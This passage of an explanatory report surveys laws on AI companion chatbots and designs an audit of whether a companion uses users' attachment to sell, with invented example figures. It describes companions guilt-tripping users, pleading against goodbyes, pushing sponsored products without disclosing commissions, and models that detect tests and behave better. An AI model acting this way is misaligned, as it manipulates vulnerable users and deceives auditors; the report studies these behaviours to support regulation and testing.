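A separate proposal from September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, expressly names AI companions. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, they also could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh doubts that providers can tell in advance where attachment turns into dependency. The limit on memory is easier to check and would also make it harder to use months of a child's confidences to sell to them, but it would not protect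 adults like Daniel.

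## Laws written for companion chatbots

American state laws on companion chatbots also mainly aim to protect children. State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to the *Supplementary Report AI Chatbots* (2026) by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science. The bills mostly require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. Rules on what a companion may sell are much rarer, and the clearest ones protect only minors or cover only chatbots that offer mental-health support.

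### California and New York

New York and California passed the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a general-purpose assistant may qualify even if its maker never intended it as a companion.

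Under New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), a system must simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Clara does all three, but an operator could argue that a companion that only answers users falls outside the law. The 2026 laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid this problem because, as *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen) explains, they cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation.

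New York requires operators to tell every user at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. California requires such a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, but it also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to take steps to keep sexually explicit images from users they know are minors.

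Neither law has a rule on advertising, commissions, subscriptions or gifts. New York's definition of a companion mentions selling only in an exemption for chatbots that a business uses strictly to give information about its own products. Daniel would learn from the required notice that Clara isn't human, which he already knows, but not who pays her operator.

The two states differ most in who can sue. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that users have no claim. In California, anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

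That right is of little use to Daniel, because hiding a commission doesn't violate SB 243. It could help someone who paid to keep talking to a companion he believed was a real woman. If the character was convincing enough to mislead a reasonable person and the operator gave no notice that it was AI, the user could argue that he lost the money because of the missing notice. SB 243 also leaves an operator's duties under other laws intact, so complying with it is no defence to a claim of deception or elder abuse.

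### What California removed

SB 243 originally went further. Its March 2025 version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This requirement applied to users of all ages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes it as a response to how addictive these conversations can be. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported it, noting that other digital products have long used variable rewards to increase engagement. Slot machines work the same way, since players who can't predict the next win have a reason to keep playing.

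The clause would have affected some sales indirectly. Linky's random draw of cards might have counted as an unpredictable reward, although the company could have argued that the app sold the draw and the chatbot gave no reward. Clara's plea to Daniel might have counted as encouraging usage. The clause would not have covered the sales of the supplement and the annuity, because a companion can recommend either without prolonging the conversation.

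The summary of the bill as amended on September 4, 2025, in the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), no longer includes the clause. The governor signed the bill about five weeks later, and the enacted law contains no version of the clause. Amendments also removed the requirement for regular outside audits and limited the three-hour reminders, originally for everyone, to minors.

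JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the legislature made substantial changes at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, also describes industry bargaining as a major limit on American rules about emotional dependence. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also opposed the March version, and the committee warned that the bill raised free-speech questions. The wording was also so broad that it covered a companion asking how a job interview went, since that encourages a response, and most users would be sorry to lose the question. The legislature could have narrowed the clause to rewards and pressure when users try to leave, but it removed the clause entirely.

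Limits on unpredictable rewards have since become a common feature of other states' bills, according to JCOTS, usually as a protection for minors.

### Utah's limits on advertising

Utah regulated advertising directly in 2025, but only for mental health chatbots. HB 452 created the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a chapter of state law that protects both adults and children. It covers a chatbot if its conversations resemble what a person would tell a licensed therapist in confidence, and if either the supplier claims it can treat or help manage mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe it can.

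When such a chatbot advertises a specific product in conversation, it must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. This requirement resembles the FTC's Endorsement Guides, but it is binding, and the state doesn't have to prove that the business relationship would have mattered to the user.

The law then limits what the supplier can do with the conversation itself. It may not use what a user tells the chatbot to:

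- decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself;
- choose which product or type of product to advertise; or
- customise how the advertisement is presented.

If the law covered Clara, her operator could show every user a labelled advertisement for a sleep supplement. Even with a label, it could not use Daniel's remarks about his bad nights to choose the advertisement, or have Clara bring up his late wife to sell the supplement. The same rule would stop an advertising network from analysing the session to choose a matching advertisement, which is the service Kontext sells. Of the American laws described here, this one does the most to stop operators from using what users confide to sell them things.

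The law has some gaps. The first limit has an exception for advertisements for the chatbot itself, so the operator could use Daniel's remark that he was leaving as a cue to advertise the annual plan. The operator still couldn't tailor the advertisement to his grief, because the third limit has no such exception. But the chapter doesn't define an advertisement, and an operator would say that "please don't go" isn't one. The section also lets a chatbot recommend a specific licensed professional. If a therapist paid for the referral, this law might not require the operator to disclose the payment, although general consumer law could.

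The definition matters more than any of these gaps. An operator that marketed Clara only as a friend would argue that she offers company, not treatment. That argument is much weaker for Character.AI's therapist characters or for a companion whose advertisements promise relief from anxiety.

HB 452 also prohibits suppliers from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties. In a bankruptcy like Character.AI's, Utah could cite that ban to protect its residents' chats with therapist characters.

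Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law and can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. A court can also order the supplier to give up the money it made and pay it to injured customers, which would make hidden commissions less attractive. In 2026 a Utah legislator proposed requiring companion chatbots generally to label advertisements and opting minors out of targeted advertising by default. The bill doesn't appear to have passed, since the Better Utah Institute, which tracks legislation, listed it as not having reached the governor.

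### Gifts and purchases in Washington and Connecticut

Washington's law comes closest to regulating sales by the companion itself. Its *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" and lists eight of them. One is asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Another is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, calls these the first prohibitions of their kind.

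These bans apply only when the operator knows the user is under 18 or when it has aimed the companion at minors. The law would cover Clara's plea almost word for word if Daniel were 15 and lived in Washington, but at 68 he gets only the notice that she is artificial, the ban on her claiming to be human, and the crisis protocol.

Even for minors, the ban on soliciting purchases is narrow. "If you loved me, you'd buy me the ring, and I can't be with someone who doesn't" clearly breaks it. "I'd look so good in that ring" probably doesn't, because the companion hasn't made the relationship depend on the gift. The ban doesn't cover a sponsored recommendation for face cream, however much the user trusts the companion, because the recommendation has nothing to do with keeping the relationship.

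Subscriptions are harder to judge because a paid companion really will stop talking to a user who stops paying, so even a truthful renewal notice presents payment as necessary to the relationship. The list gives examples of manipulative techniques, and a plain notice from the app rather than the character is hard to call manipulative. The same message from a tearful character is much more likely to break the rule. A quarrel that uses up a user's free messages, like the one in Chen and Hiniker's interviews, falls in between, because the companion creates the need to make up and the request for payment then comes from the app.

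Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has nearly the same list, also only for users under 18. It covers operators that have reason to believe a user is a minor, so they can't avoid it simply by never asking about age. In other respects it is weaker than Washington's law. It targets techniques "intended to extend interaction", and an operator whose companion learned during training to plead would deny any such intent. It also requires operators to take measures that meet "industry standards", which may be lax in an industry this young.

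Connecticut also bans optimising engagement in any way that disregards the other prohibitions. If an operator found through A/B testing that sad goodbyes kept teenagers talking, and then adopted them, the state could challenge that decision as well as the messages.

Washington treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and injured people can sue. Private claimants must show an injury to their business or property, so a family that lost money on virtual gifts would have a stronger claim than one whose child was only distressed. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the rules.

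Connecticut does protect adults in one respect. Since October 1, 2026, a company selling an AI subscription to any consumer in the state has had to disclose the key terms in writing, including any limits on use and whether it can reduce or remove features, and get written acceptance before charging. At renewal it must disclose new or changed limits. Clara's operator might therefore have to tell Daniel, before he paid for another year, that it had given itself the right to change her. This would be useful to someone attached to a particular character, as Replika's users found in 2023, but the law doesn't restrict what Clara says to get him to renew.

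### Why adults get less

JCOTS found documented emotional harm from chatbots among both adults and minors, but little scientific evidence about minors in particular. The different treatment of minors and adults is therefore due in good part to law and politics. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws, with an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. Adults also have a stronger claim to choose their own conversations. An adult who wants a clingy, melodramatic companion may object to a law forbidding one, and might have a First Amendment argument.

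Those objections are much weaker against a rule about money. A state could let an adult have a companion that weeps at every goodbye but forbid it to do so while a payment screen is open. JCOTS recommends a related rule, a "friction-free exit" for users of all ages, which would prohibit manipulative designs that make leaving harder than staying. None of its policy options covers paid recommendations.

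### China's draft measures

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published broader draft measures on human-like interactive AI. The draft covers services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, and most of its protections apply to adults. Any final version may word them differently.

Two of the draft's prohibitions are directly relevant to selling. Providers may not harm users' dignity or mental health through emotional manipulation, or use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. The second ban could cover all three of Daniel's purchases. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it doesn't require significant harm, and unlike Washington's law, it doesn't require a payment to be framed as the price of the relationship. Providers must also offer an easy way to leave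 and may not obstruct users who want to, so Clara's plea could break the rules even if Daniel spent nothing.

The draft has special rules for older people. For example, a provider may not simulate an elderly user's relatives, which would rule out a companion modelled on Daniel's late wife, even though some widowers would want one. Parents must be able to block spending by minors.

The phrase "unreasonable decisions" is the provision's weakness because it leaves officials to decide whether even a $120 subscription qualifies. The same list bans content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the provision is part of a system of speech control that American courts would not accept. A legislature elsewhere could still borrow the idea of an emotional trap and apply it to purchases.

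### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, having passed the House of Representatives. It would ban the use of minors' data for targeted advertising on a range of online services, including chatbots, so an operator could not choose advertisements based on what a teenager had confided. The ban would not cover adults' data. The CHATBOT Act, still at an early stage, would forbid companies to imply when advertising a chatbot that it holds a professional licence.

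Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block states from passing laws on the matters it covers. It mainly covers notices, break reminders and harmful content for minors, and it doesn't cover purchases. A court would have to decide whether Washington's ban on soliciting gifts dealt with a matter the Act covers.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced any state companion law so far. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* explains that an executive order can't override a state statute by itself. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The FTC argued for pre-emption in July 2026, but it did so in a proposed statement, which doesn't suspend any state's law. Laws that cover adults are more vulnerable to a future challenge than those limited to children, which gives states another reason to leave out adults like Daniel.

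| Law | Who is protected | Rule on selling | Who enforces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | None | Injured users | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York Article 47 | All users | None | Attorney general | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | All users of mental-health chatbots | Advertisements need labels, and conversations may not be used to target them, with an exception for the chatbot's own | Division of Consumer Protection | In force since May 7, 2025 |
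| Washington HB 2225 | Minors, for the selling rule | No soliciting of purchases framed as necessary to the relationship | Attorney general and injured users | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, companion rules | Minors, for the selling rule | Nearly the same as Washington's | Attorney general | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, subscription rules | All consumers | Written disclosure and acceptance of key terms | Attorney general | In force since October 1, 2026 |
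| China's draft measures | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | No emotional traps that induce unreasonable decisions | Internet regulator and other agencies | Draft published December 2025; any final text may differ |

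## How to test whether a companion uses the relationship to sell

To find out whether a companion uses the relationship to sell, an auditor has to compare conversations that differ only in the user's relationship with the companion or in whether the operator earns a commission. Daniel's chat log is not enough, because Clara might have recommended the same supplement without a commission, or given the same pitch to a stranger.

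### What existing tests score

The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 older models for six kinds of dark pattern, and AI graders found one in 48% of the replies. Two of the categories come close to selling. Brand bias (making the developer's own products look better than its rivals') appeared in 29% of replies to the prompts designed to provoke it. User retention appeared in 77%, but that category covers any attempt to foster a sense of friendship, so a reply could count without resisting a goodbye or mentioning money. Each model gave one reply to each prompt, so the results can't show what a companion does after months of conversation.

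*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests companionship more directly, using 368 messages based on Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots. In one, a user says the chatbot is the only one who understands them. Graders mark whether each reply encourages the bond, for example by claiming human feelings, or maintains a boundary, for example by suggesting that the user talk to friends. All four models tested encouraged the bond much more often than they maintained a boundary. But no message involves a purchase, and a companion that scores badly may be warm without trying to sell anything.

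Developers also test for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, giving the model a hidden goal in each conversation. In one experiment, quite similar to Clara's pitch, participants discussed two invented supplements, for sleep or another complaint, and could then give up part of their payment for a short trial of one. The researchers also counted eight manipulative cues, including guilt, fear and false urgency, in conversations about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. However, these participants had only just started talking to the model, and no commission depended on its success.

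Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each with ten models. The models avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the evaluations that tested for it, but the simulated users had secret instructions to provoke failures, so this isn't the rate an ordinary user would see. *CoMPASS* (2026) compares ordinary conversations with ones that push a model towards human-like claims, attachment and dependence. Combined pressure raised the overall score of six of the eight models, and the exceptions were both Claude models. A Gemini 3 Flash reply that began "You aren't just a session of data to me" received the maximum score.

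Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful design for this purpose in *Beyond Small Talk*. They gave models the same user message after different histories, some full of intimate disclosures and others of small talk. The replies differed, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The difference grew as intimate disclosures accumulated, and it usually lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk. A test that starts from a blank conversation could therefore miss behaviour that appears only with a history. But each history lasted for only one conversation, and the models had nothing to sell.

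No published test appears to combine a long relationship with a commercial incentive. The flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues include the incentive, but the customer is a stranger. The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, described earlier, involves something like a relationship but no product to sell.

### Varying the relationship and the commission

Suppose an auditor has a working copy of Clara and prepares four groups of conversations. Every conversation begins with the user saying, "I slept badly again." The user is new in two of the groups, while in the other two, Clara's memory store and message history contain eight months of nightly conversation.

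Clara can also see a list of sleep supplements. For each conversation, the auditor marks one of them at random. In the paid groups, the system prompt tells Clara that the operator earns a commission on the marked product. In the unpaid groups, she sees the same list without that line. Let p be the share of conversations that end with her recommending the marked product, which in the paid groups is a sponsored recommendation. The invented results are:

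| | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 20% | 30% |
| Long-standing user | 24% | 62% |

The relationship effect is how much more the commission changes Clara's behaviour towards long-standing users than towards new ones:

(p long, paid − p long, unpaid) − (p new, paid − p new, unpaid)

Payment raises the rate at which Clara recommends the product from 24% to 62% among long-standing users, and from 20% to 30% among newer users. The increase is 28 percentage points larger among long-standing users ((62 − 24) − (30 − 20)). Comparing only the two paid groups would give 32 points, but 4 of those points aren't due to payment, because Clara recommends the product slightly more often to long-standing users even when nobody pays.

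With 400 independent conversations in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 37 points. To calculate it, the auditor works out p(1 − p)/400 for each group, adds the four results and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 28-point estimate. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

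The difference is calculated from four uncertain rates, so detecting a small effect takes many conversations. The auditor would need roughly 2,500 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 percentage points.

The conversations also have to be independent. If each group had 40 invented users with ten conversations each, and conversations with the same user had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about 13 to 43 points. Using the same invented users in all four groups would help, because each user's results could then be compared across groups.

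Clara could have a relationship effect of zero and still be selling aggressively to everyone. If a commission raised her rate from 20% to 80% for both new and long-standing users, the formula would give zero. The auditor should therefore publish all four rates.

The answer can also depend on whether one measures change in percentage points or in odds. Suppose a commission raises the recommendation rate from 2% to 6% for new users and from 20% to 38% for long-standing ones. The increase is 14 points larger for long-standing users, which is the relationship effect. But the commission multiplies the odds of a recommendation by 3.1 for new users and by only 2.5 for long-standing ones. Percentage points are more useful to a regulator, who wants to know how many more people receive the pitch. In Clara's case the two measures agree.

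### What counts as the relationship

Eight months of conversation gives the model more text, more facts about the user and a more intimate history, and any of these could produce the 28 points. Two extra pairs of groups would help separate these causes. In one, users talk for eight months about the weather and the garden, so the history is just as long but not intimate. In the other, the users are new, but Clara gets a plain profile showing that they are widowed, sleep badly and have some savings.

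If the profile alone produced most of the effect, the problem would be the use of personal information rather than the bond. A rule like Utah's, which stops mental health chatbots from using conversations to target advertisements, would address much of that problem. If only the intimate history produced the effect, limits on targeting would be less useful than limits on what Clara may say.

In a test, a single tearful confession probably can't stand in for an eight-month relationship. Kwok and colleagues found clearer differences when they varied the depth and duration of disclosure together than when they varied only the most intimate moment.

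Switching the commission on with a line in the system prompt tests how Clara responds to an instruction. If the operator trained her on sales, the preference for selling is in the model's weights, and deleting that line won't remove it. The auditor would have to compare the model from before and after that training, and only the operator can supply both versions.

For the annual plan, the auditor can vary the renewal instead of the commission. The user says he is leaving, as in the farewell tests in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In half the conversations his subscription ends that day, and in the other half he has already paid for several years. The auditor counts how often Clara pleads with him to stay. If she pleads equally often in both halves, or has no information about renewals, the pleading is more likely to be a general habit. The operator may still profit from the habit,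 but this test couldn't show that the renewal caused the pleading.

### What the rate leaves out

A passing mention and a tearful plea count equally in the recommendation rate, so graders also need to record how Clara makes each recommendation. They should use separate categories for appeals to love ("I'm only suggesting it because I love you"), guilt ("I'll worry all night if you don't try it") and loss ("I can't lose you too"). De Freitas gives a reason to look closely at guilt, since a companion's simulated distress may draw on the user's impulse to look after it.

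Graders should count an appeal to the relationship only if it supports the purchase. One participant Chen and Hiniker interviewed told his companion that he was tired of studying, and its reply raised the possibility that he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. That reply was clingy, but the companion wasn't selling anything. If graders counted every such remark, they would wrongly conclude that clingy companions were using the relationship to sell.

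Timing needs more care, because pitches for sleep supplements will naturally follow complaints about sleep. The auditor can choose a product unrelated to the user's distress and vary when the distress appears. For example, the user might mention his wedding anniversary in his fifth message or his fifteenth. If Clara's pitch for walking shoes moves with it, she is probably responding to his distress. The auditor should check several messages after he mentions the anniversary, since a disclosure can affect a model's replies for a while.

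The auditor can test whether Clara puts the commission ahead of the user's interests by giving her a choice of two supplements to recommend, one at $25 a month and one at $60, with the commission attached to the $60 one. Both have the same ingredients and dose, so nobody has to judge which is better. Graders can also record whether she mentions the commission in text the user sees, either before she names the product or along with it.

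An auditor can measure regret only with real buyers. Salvi and colleagues measured it by offering participants the choice between book and cash again after the debriefing. An auditor could improve on this by also debriefing a group that received the same pitch without a commission, and telling them that nobody had paid for it. The auditor could then subtract that group's regret to remove the part that comes from simply being in such a study.

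### Taking the affection out of a pitch

Finding out whether affection increases sales takes a separate experiment from the test of Clara's behaviour, in which people receive pitches that differ only in their relational phrases. One version might read, "I hate to think of you lying awake, Daniel. We've had so many nights together, and I want you to rest. This one contains magnesium and costs $60 a month." The other would keep the last sentence and replace the first two with neutral ones, perhaps about the packaging and delivery. The replacements would be about as long as the originals, because a longer pitch might sell better for its length alone.

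Suppose the researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to the two versions, and 18% of those who see the affectionate pitch order the supplement, compared with 11% of the others. The affectionate phrases raised sales by 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11. No other part of the pitch could explain the difference, because the two versions are otherwise identical.

Counting manipulative phrases can't replace this experiment. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such cues didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. In their health experiment, when the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, people who already leaned towards the favoured supplement were less likely to become surer of it after talking to the model than after reading information cards. A companion that often appeals to guilt might likewise sell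 less.

Researchers need to record what people buy, not just whether they notice the sales tactic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who identified manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

The choice of participants matters as much as the wording. Someone who met Clara ten minutes ago may find "so many nights together" absurd, so the affectionate pitch might do worse with newcomers. The researchers should therefore test both pitches on long-standing users and on newcomers, which again gives four groups. Subtracting the phrases' effect on newcomers from their effect on long-standing users shows how much more they affect people who have a relationship with her.

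### Simulated users and automated graders

The two long-standing groups would need 800 people in long relationships with a companion. Such people are hard to recruit, so most tests will use a language model to play the user. These simulated users are poor at walking away. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and real clients of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each chat, a model wrote the client's next message, and Chen compared it with the client's actual message.

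Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance to the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers kept weighing the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Adding an instruction to the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because simulated versions of customers who did buy then showed too little interest.

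If simulated users were too patient to the same degree in all four of Clara's groups, subtracting one group's results from another's would remove much of the error. But a model playing a widower with eight months of memories may keep the conversation going even longer than one playing a newcomer, which would give Clara more chances to sell and inflate the relationship effect. To avoid this, the auditor could take real conversations from users who consent, stop each at a chosen point and ask Clara only for her next message. This removes the need for simulated users but shows the auditor only one step of the sale.

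Automated graders also make mistakes. Most of the human experts who reviewed conversations from ImpactBench agreed with its AI grader in 83.3% of cases. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had eight leading models compare pairs of replies that contained the same advertisement in different places. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions. Those decisions were often matters of taste, such as which version read more naturally. A grader can much more easily judge whether Clara named a product, but perhaps not whether she appealed to guilt. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests how well AI graders detect unsafe conversations with companions, and a sales test would need a similar collection of pitches that people had already labelled.

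Grading errors can hide an effect. If a grader catches 90% of recommendations of the marked product and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, at the same rates in every group, the 28-point effect will measure as about 24 points. If the grader mistakes warmth for salesmanship, the error could inflate or shrink the measured effect, since Clara may be warmer in some groups than in others. Graders shouldn't know which group a conversation came from, and people should check a sample from each group.

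Simple software faults can badly distort a test's results. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight-booking test, they limited their grader model to 64 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The grader used them all on reasoning and returned no answer. Their software recorded these blanks as unclear, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied about 65%. An auditor can catch such faults by including some conversations whose correct grades are already known.

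A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Clara might recommend the cheaper supplement because the suspiciously similar labels, or eight months of memories that all seem to come from the same author, reveal the test. If the invented histories revealed it, she would behave best in the long-standing groups, and the test would understate the effect of the relationship. Using real products and donated chat histories would make detection less likely. The best check is to compare her behaviour in the test with her behaviour towards paying customers.

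### Studying attachment without exploiting it

In the most direct human experiment, researchers would give lonely people a companion for eight months and then have it sell them something they didn't need. That would be indefensible, because the researchers would be creating the vulnerability to exploit it.

A better approach is to recruit people who already use a companion that sells to them, and remove the relational phrases from its pitches for half of them. Nobody then faces more pressure than the app would have applied anyway. This also fits Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, which compares people's situation with having no AI companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. The half who receive plain pitches have something like the responsibly designed companion.

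This approach is difficult because the operator has to cooperate and the researchers must be willing to let some pressure continue while they watch. They should refund whatever participants buy and exclude anyone in crisis or recently bereaved, though the study would then provide the least evidence about some of the people most at risk.

Debriefing could also hurt participants. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood what had happened. This works well when people have no existing relationship with the AI. But for someone who relies on a companion every night, learning that its expressions of concern were partly a sales technique could spoil a relationship they valued. Researchers could tell people when they join that the study concerns their companion's recommendations, though this would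 make some of them warier than ordinary users.

### Auditing from outside and from inside

Kran and colleagues could test language models but not the private system prompts that companies add to their products. Any test of a model on its own has this limit, because the same model could run Clara or help someone with a tax return. An outside auditor can avoid the problem by testing the app itself.

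Rauh and colleagues, for example, audited five apps using factory-reset phones and accounts that nobody could trace to them, so the apps had no obvious reason to treat them differently from other new customers. Because they tested whole products, they could record shop screens, cancellation steps and notifications, which a test of the model would not reveal.

An outside auditor, however, can't switch off Clara's commission or, without access to her memory store, simulate an eight-month relationship. The auditor could instead talk to her every night for eight months from some accounts, open others shortly before the test, and send the same message from all of them. That would fill in only the paid column of the table. For the rest, the auditor would have to wait for a sponsor to join or leave, then check whether recommendations of its product changed more in the old accounts than in the new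 ones. Affiliate links may reveal some sponsors, since they usually carry a code that identifies who earns the commission. With a few dozen accounts, the auditor could detect a crude scheme but would probably miss a subtle one.

Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. An auditor with that access can load the same history into all four groups and change only the commission. The logs can also show what happened to paying customers, including which memories the software sent to the model just before each pitch. If the software sent "wife died in March" along with a line about the supplement, the auditor can see that Clara had both and doesn't have to infer it from her words.

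An operator that hosts the test might supply a copy of the companion that behaves better than the public app. To check for this, the auditor should send the same messages to both, using outside accounts for the public app, and compare the replies. The logs also contain some of the most private conversations people have. To protect them, the auditor could run the counting software on the operator's machines, take away only totals, and get users' permission before anyone reads their chats.

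An operator that wants to allow such an audit should keep each version of the system prompt and the model, along with records of which experiment each user was in, which memories were sent with each message, and the commission on each product at the time.

### What each measure could help to prove

The tests measure behaviour, and the law usually requires something more specific:

| Measure | What it could help to prove | What it could not prove |
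|---|---|---|
| Relationship effect | The system exploits trust (undue influence) or a position of power (the European rules) | Daniel trusted Clara, or bought because he did |
| Appeals to love, guilt or loss | Unfair persuasion or pressure | The pressure overcame anyone's judgement |
| Pitches that follow distress | The system takes advantage of misfortune or vulnerability | Anyone at the company intended it |
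| A dearer product that is no better | Financial injury for an unfairness case, and an inequitable result in California | Attachment played any part |
| Hidden sponsorship | The operator failed to disclose a material connection | Buyers would have chosen differently if they had known |
| Regret after debriefing | The hidden fact matters to buyers | The product was bad, or a court should undo the sale |
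| Pitches with and without relational phrases | Affection leads people to buy when they otherwise wouldn't | It changed Daniel's decision |

No single measure would win a case. A regulator with evidence that Clara recommends a more expensive product and that the relationship effect is large could argue that the operator uses attachment to sell people worse products. The first finding alone wouldn't show that Clara exploits anyone's trust, and the second wouldn't show that anyone lost money.

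In the test, Clara recommends the marked supplement in 62% of long conversations with a commission and 24% of those without one. If a commission never makes her less likely to recommend it, then 38 of every 62 recommendations made with a commission, about 61%, happen only because of the money. So if Daniel resembles the users in the test, the commission is more likely than not the reason Clara recommended the supplement to him. The test doesn't show why he bought it. A court would want evidence of that from his own conversations, such as a message in which he told her that he was only doing it for her.

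An operator that saw a 28-point relationship effect and left Clara unchanged could hardly claim not to have known about it. Operators therefore have a reason not to run the test unless a regulator requires it.
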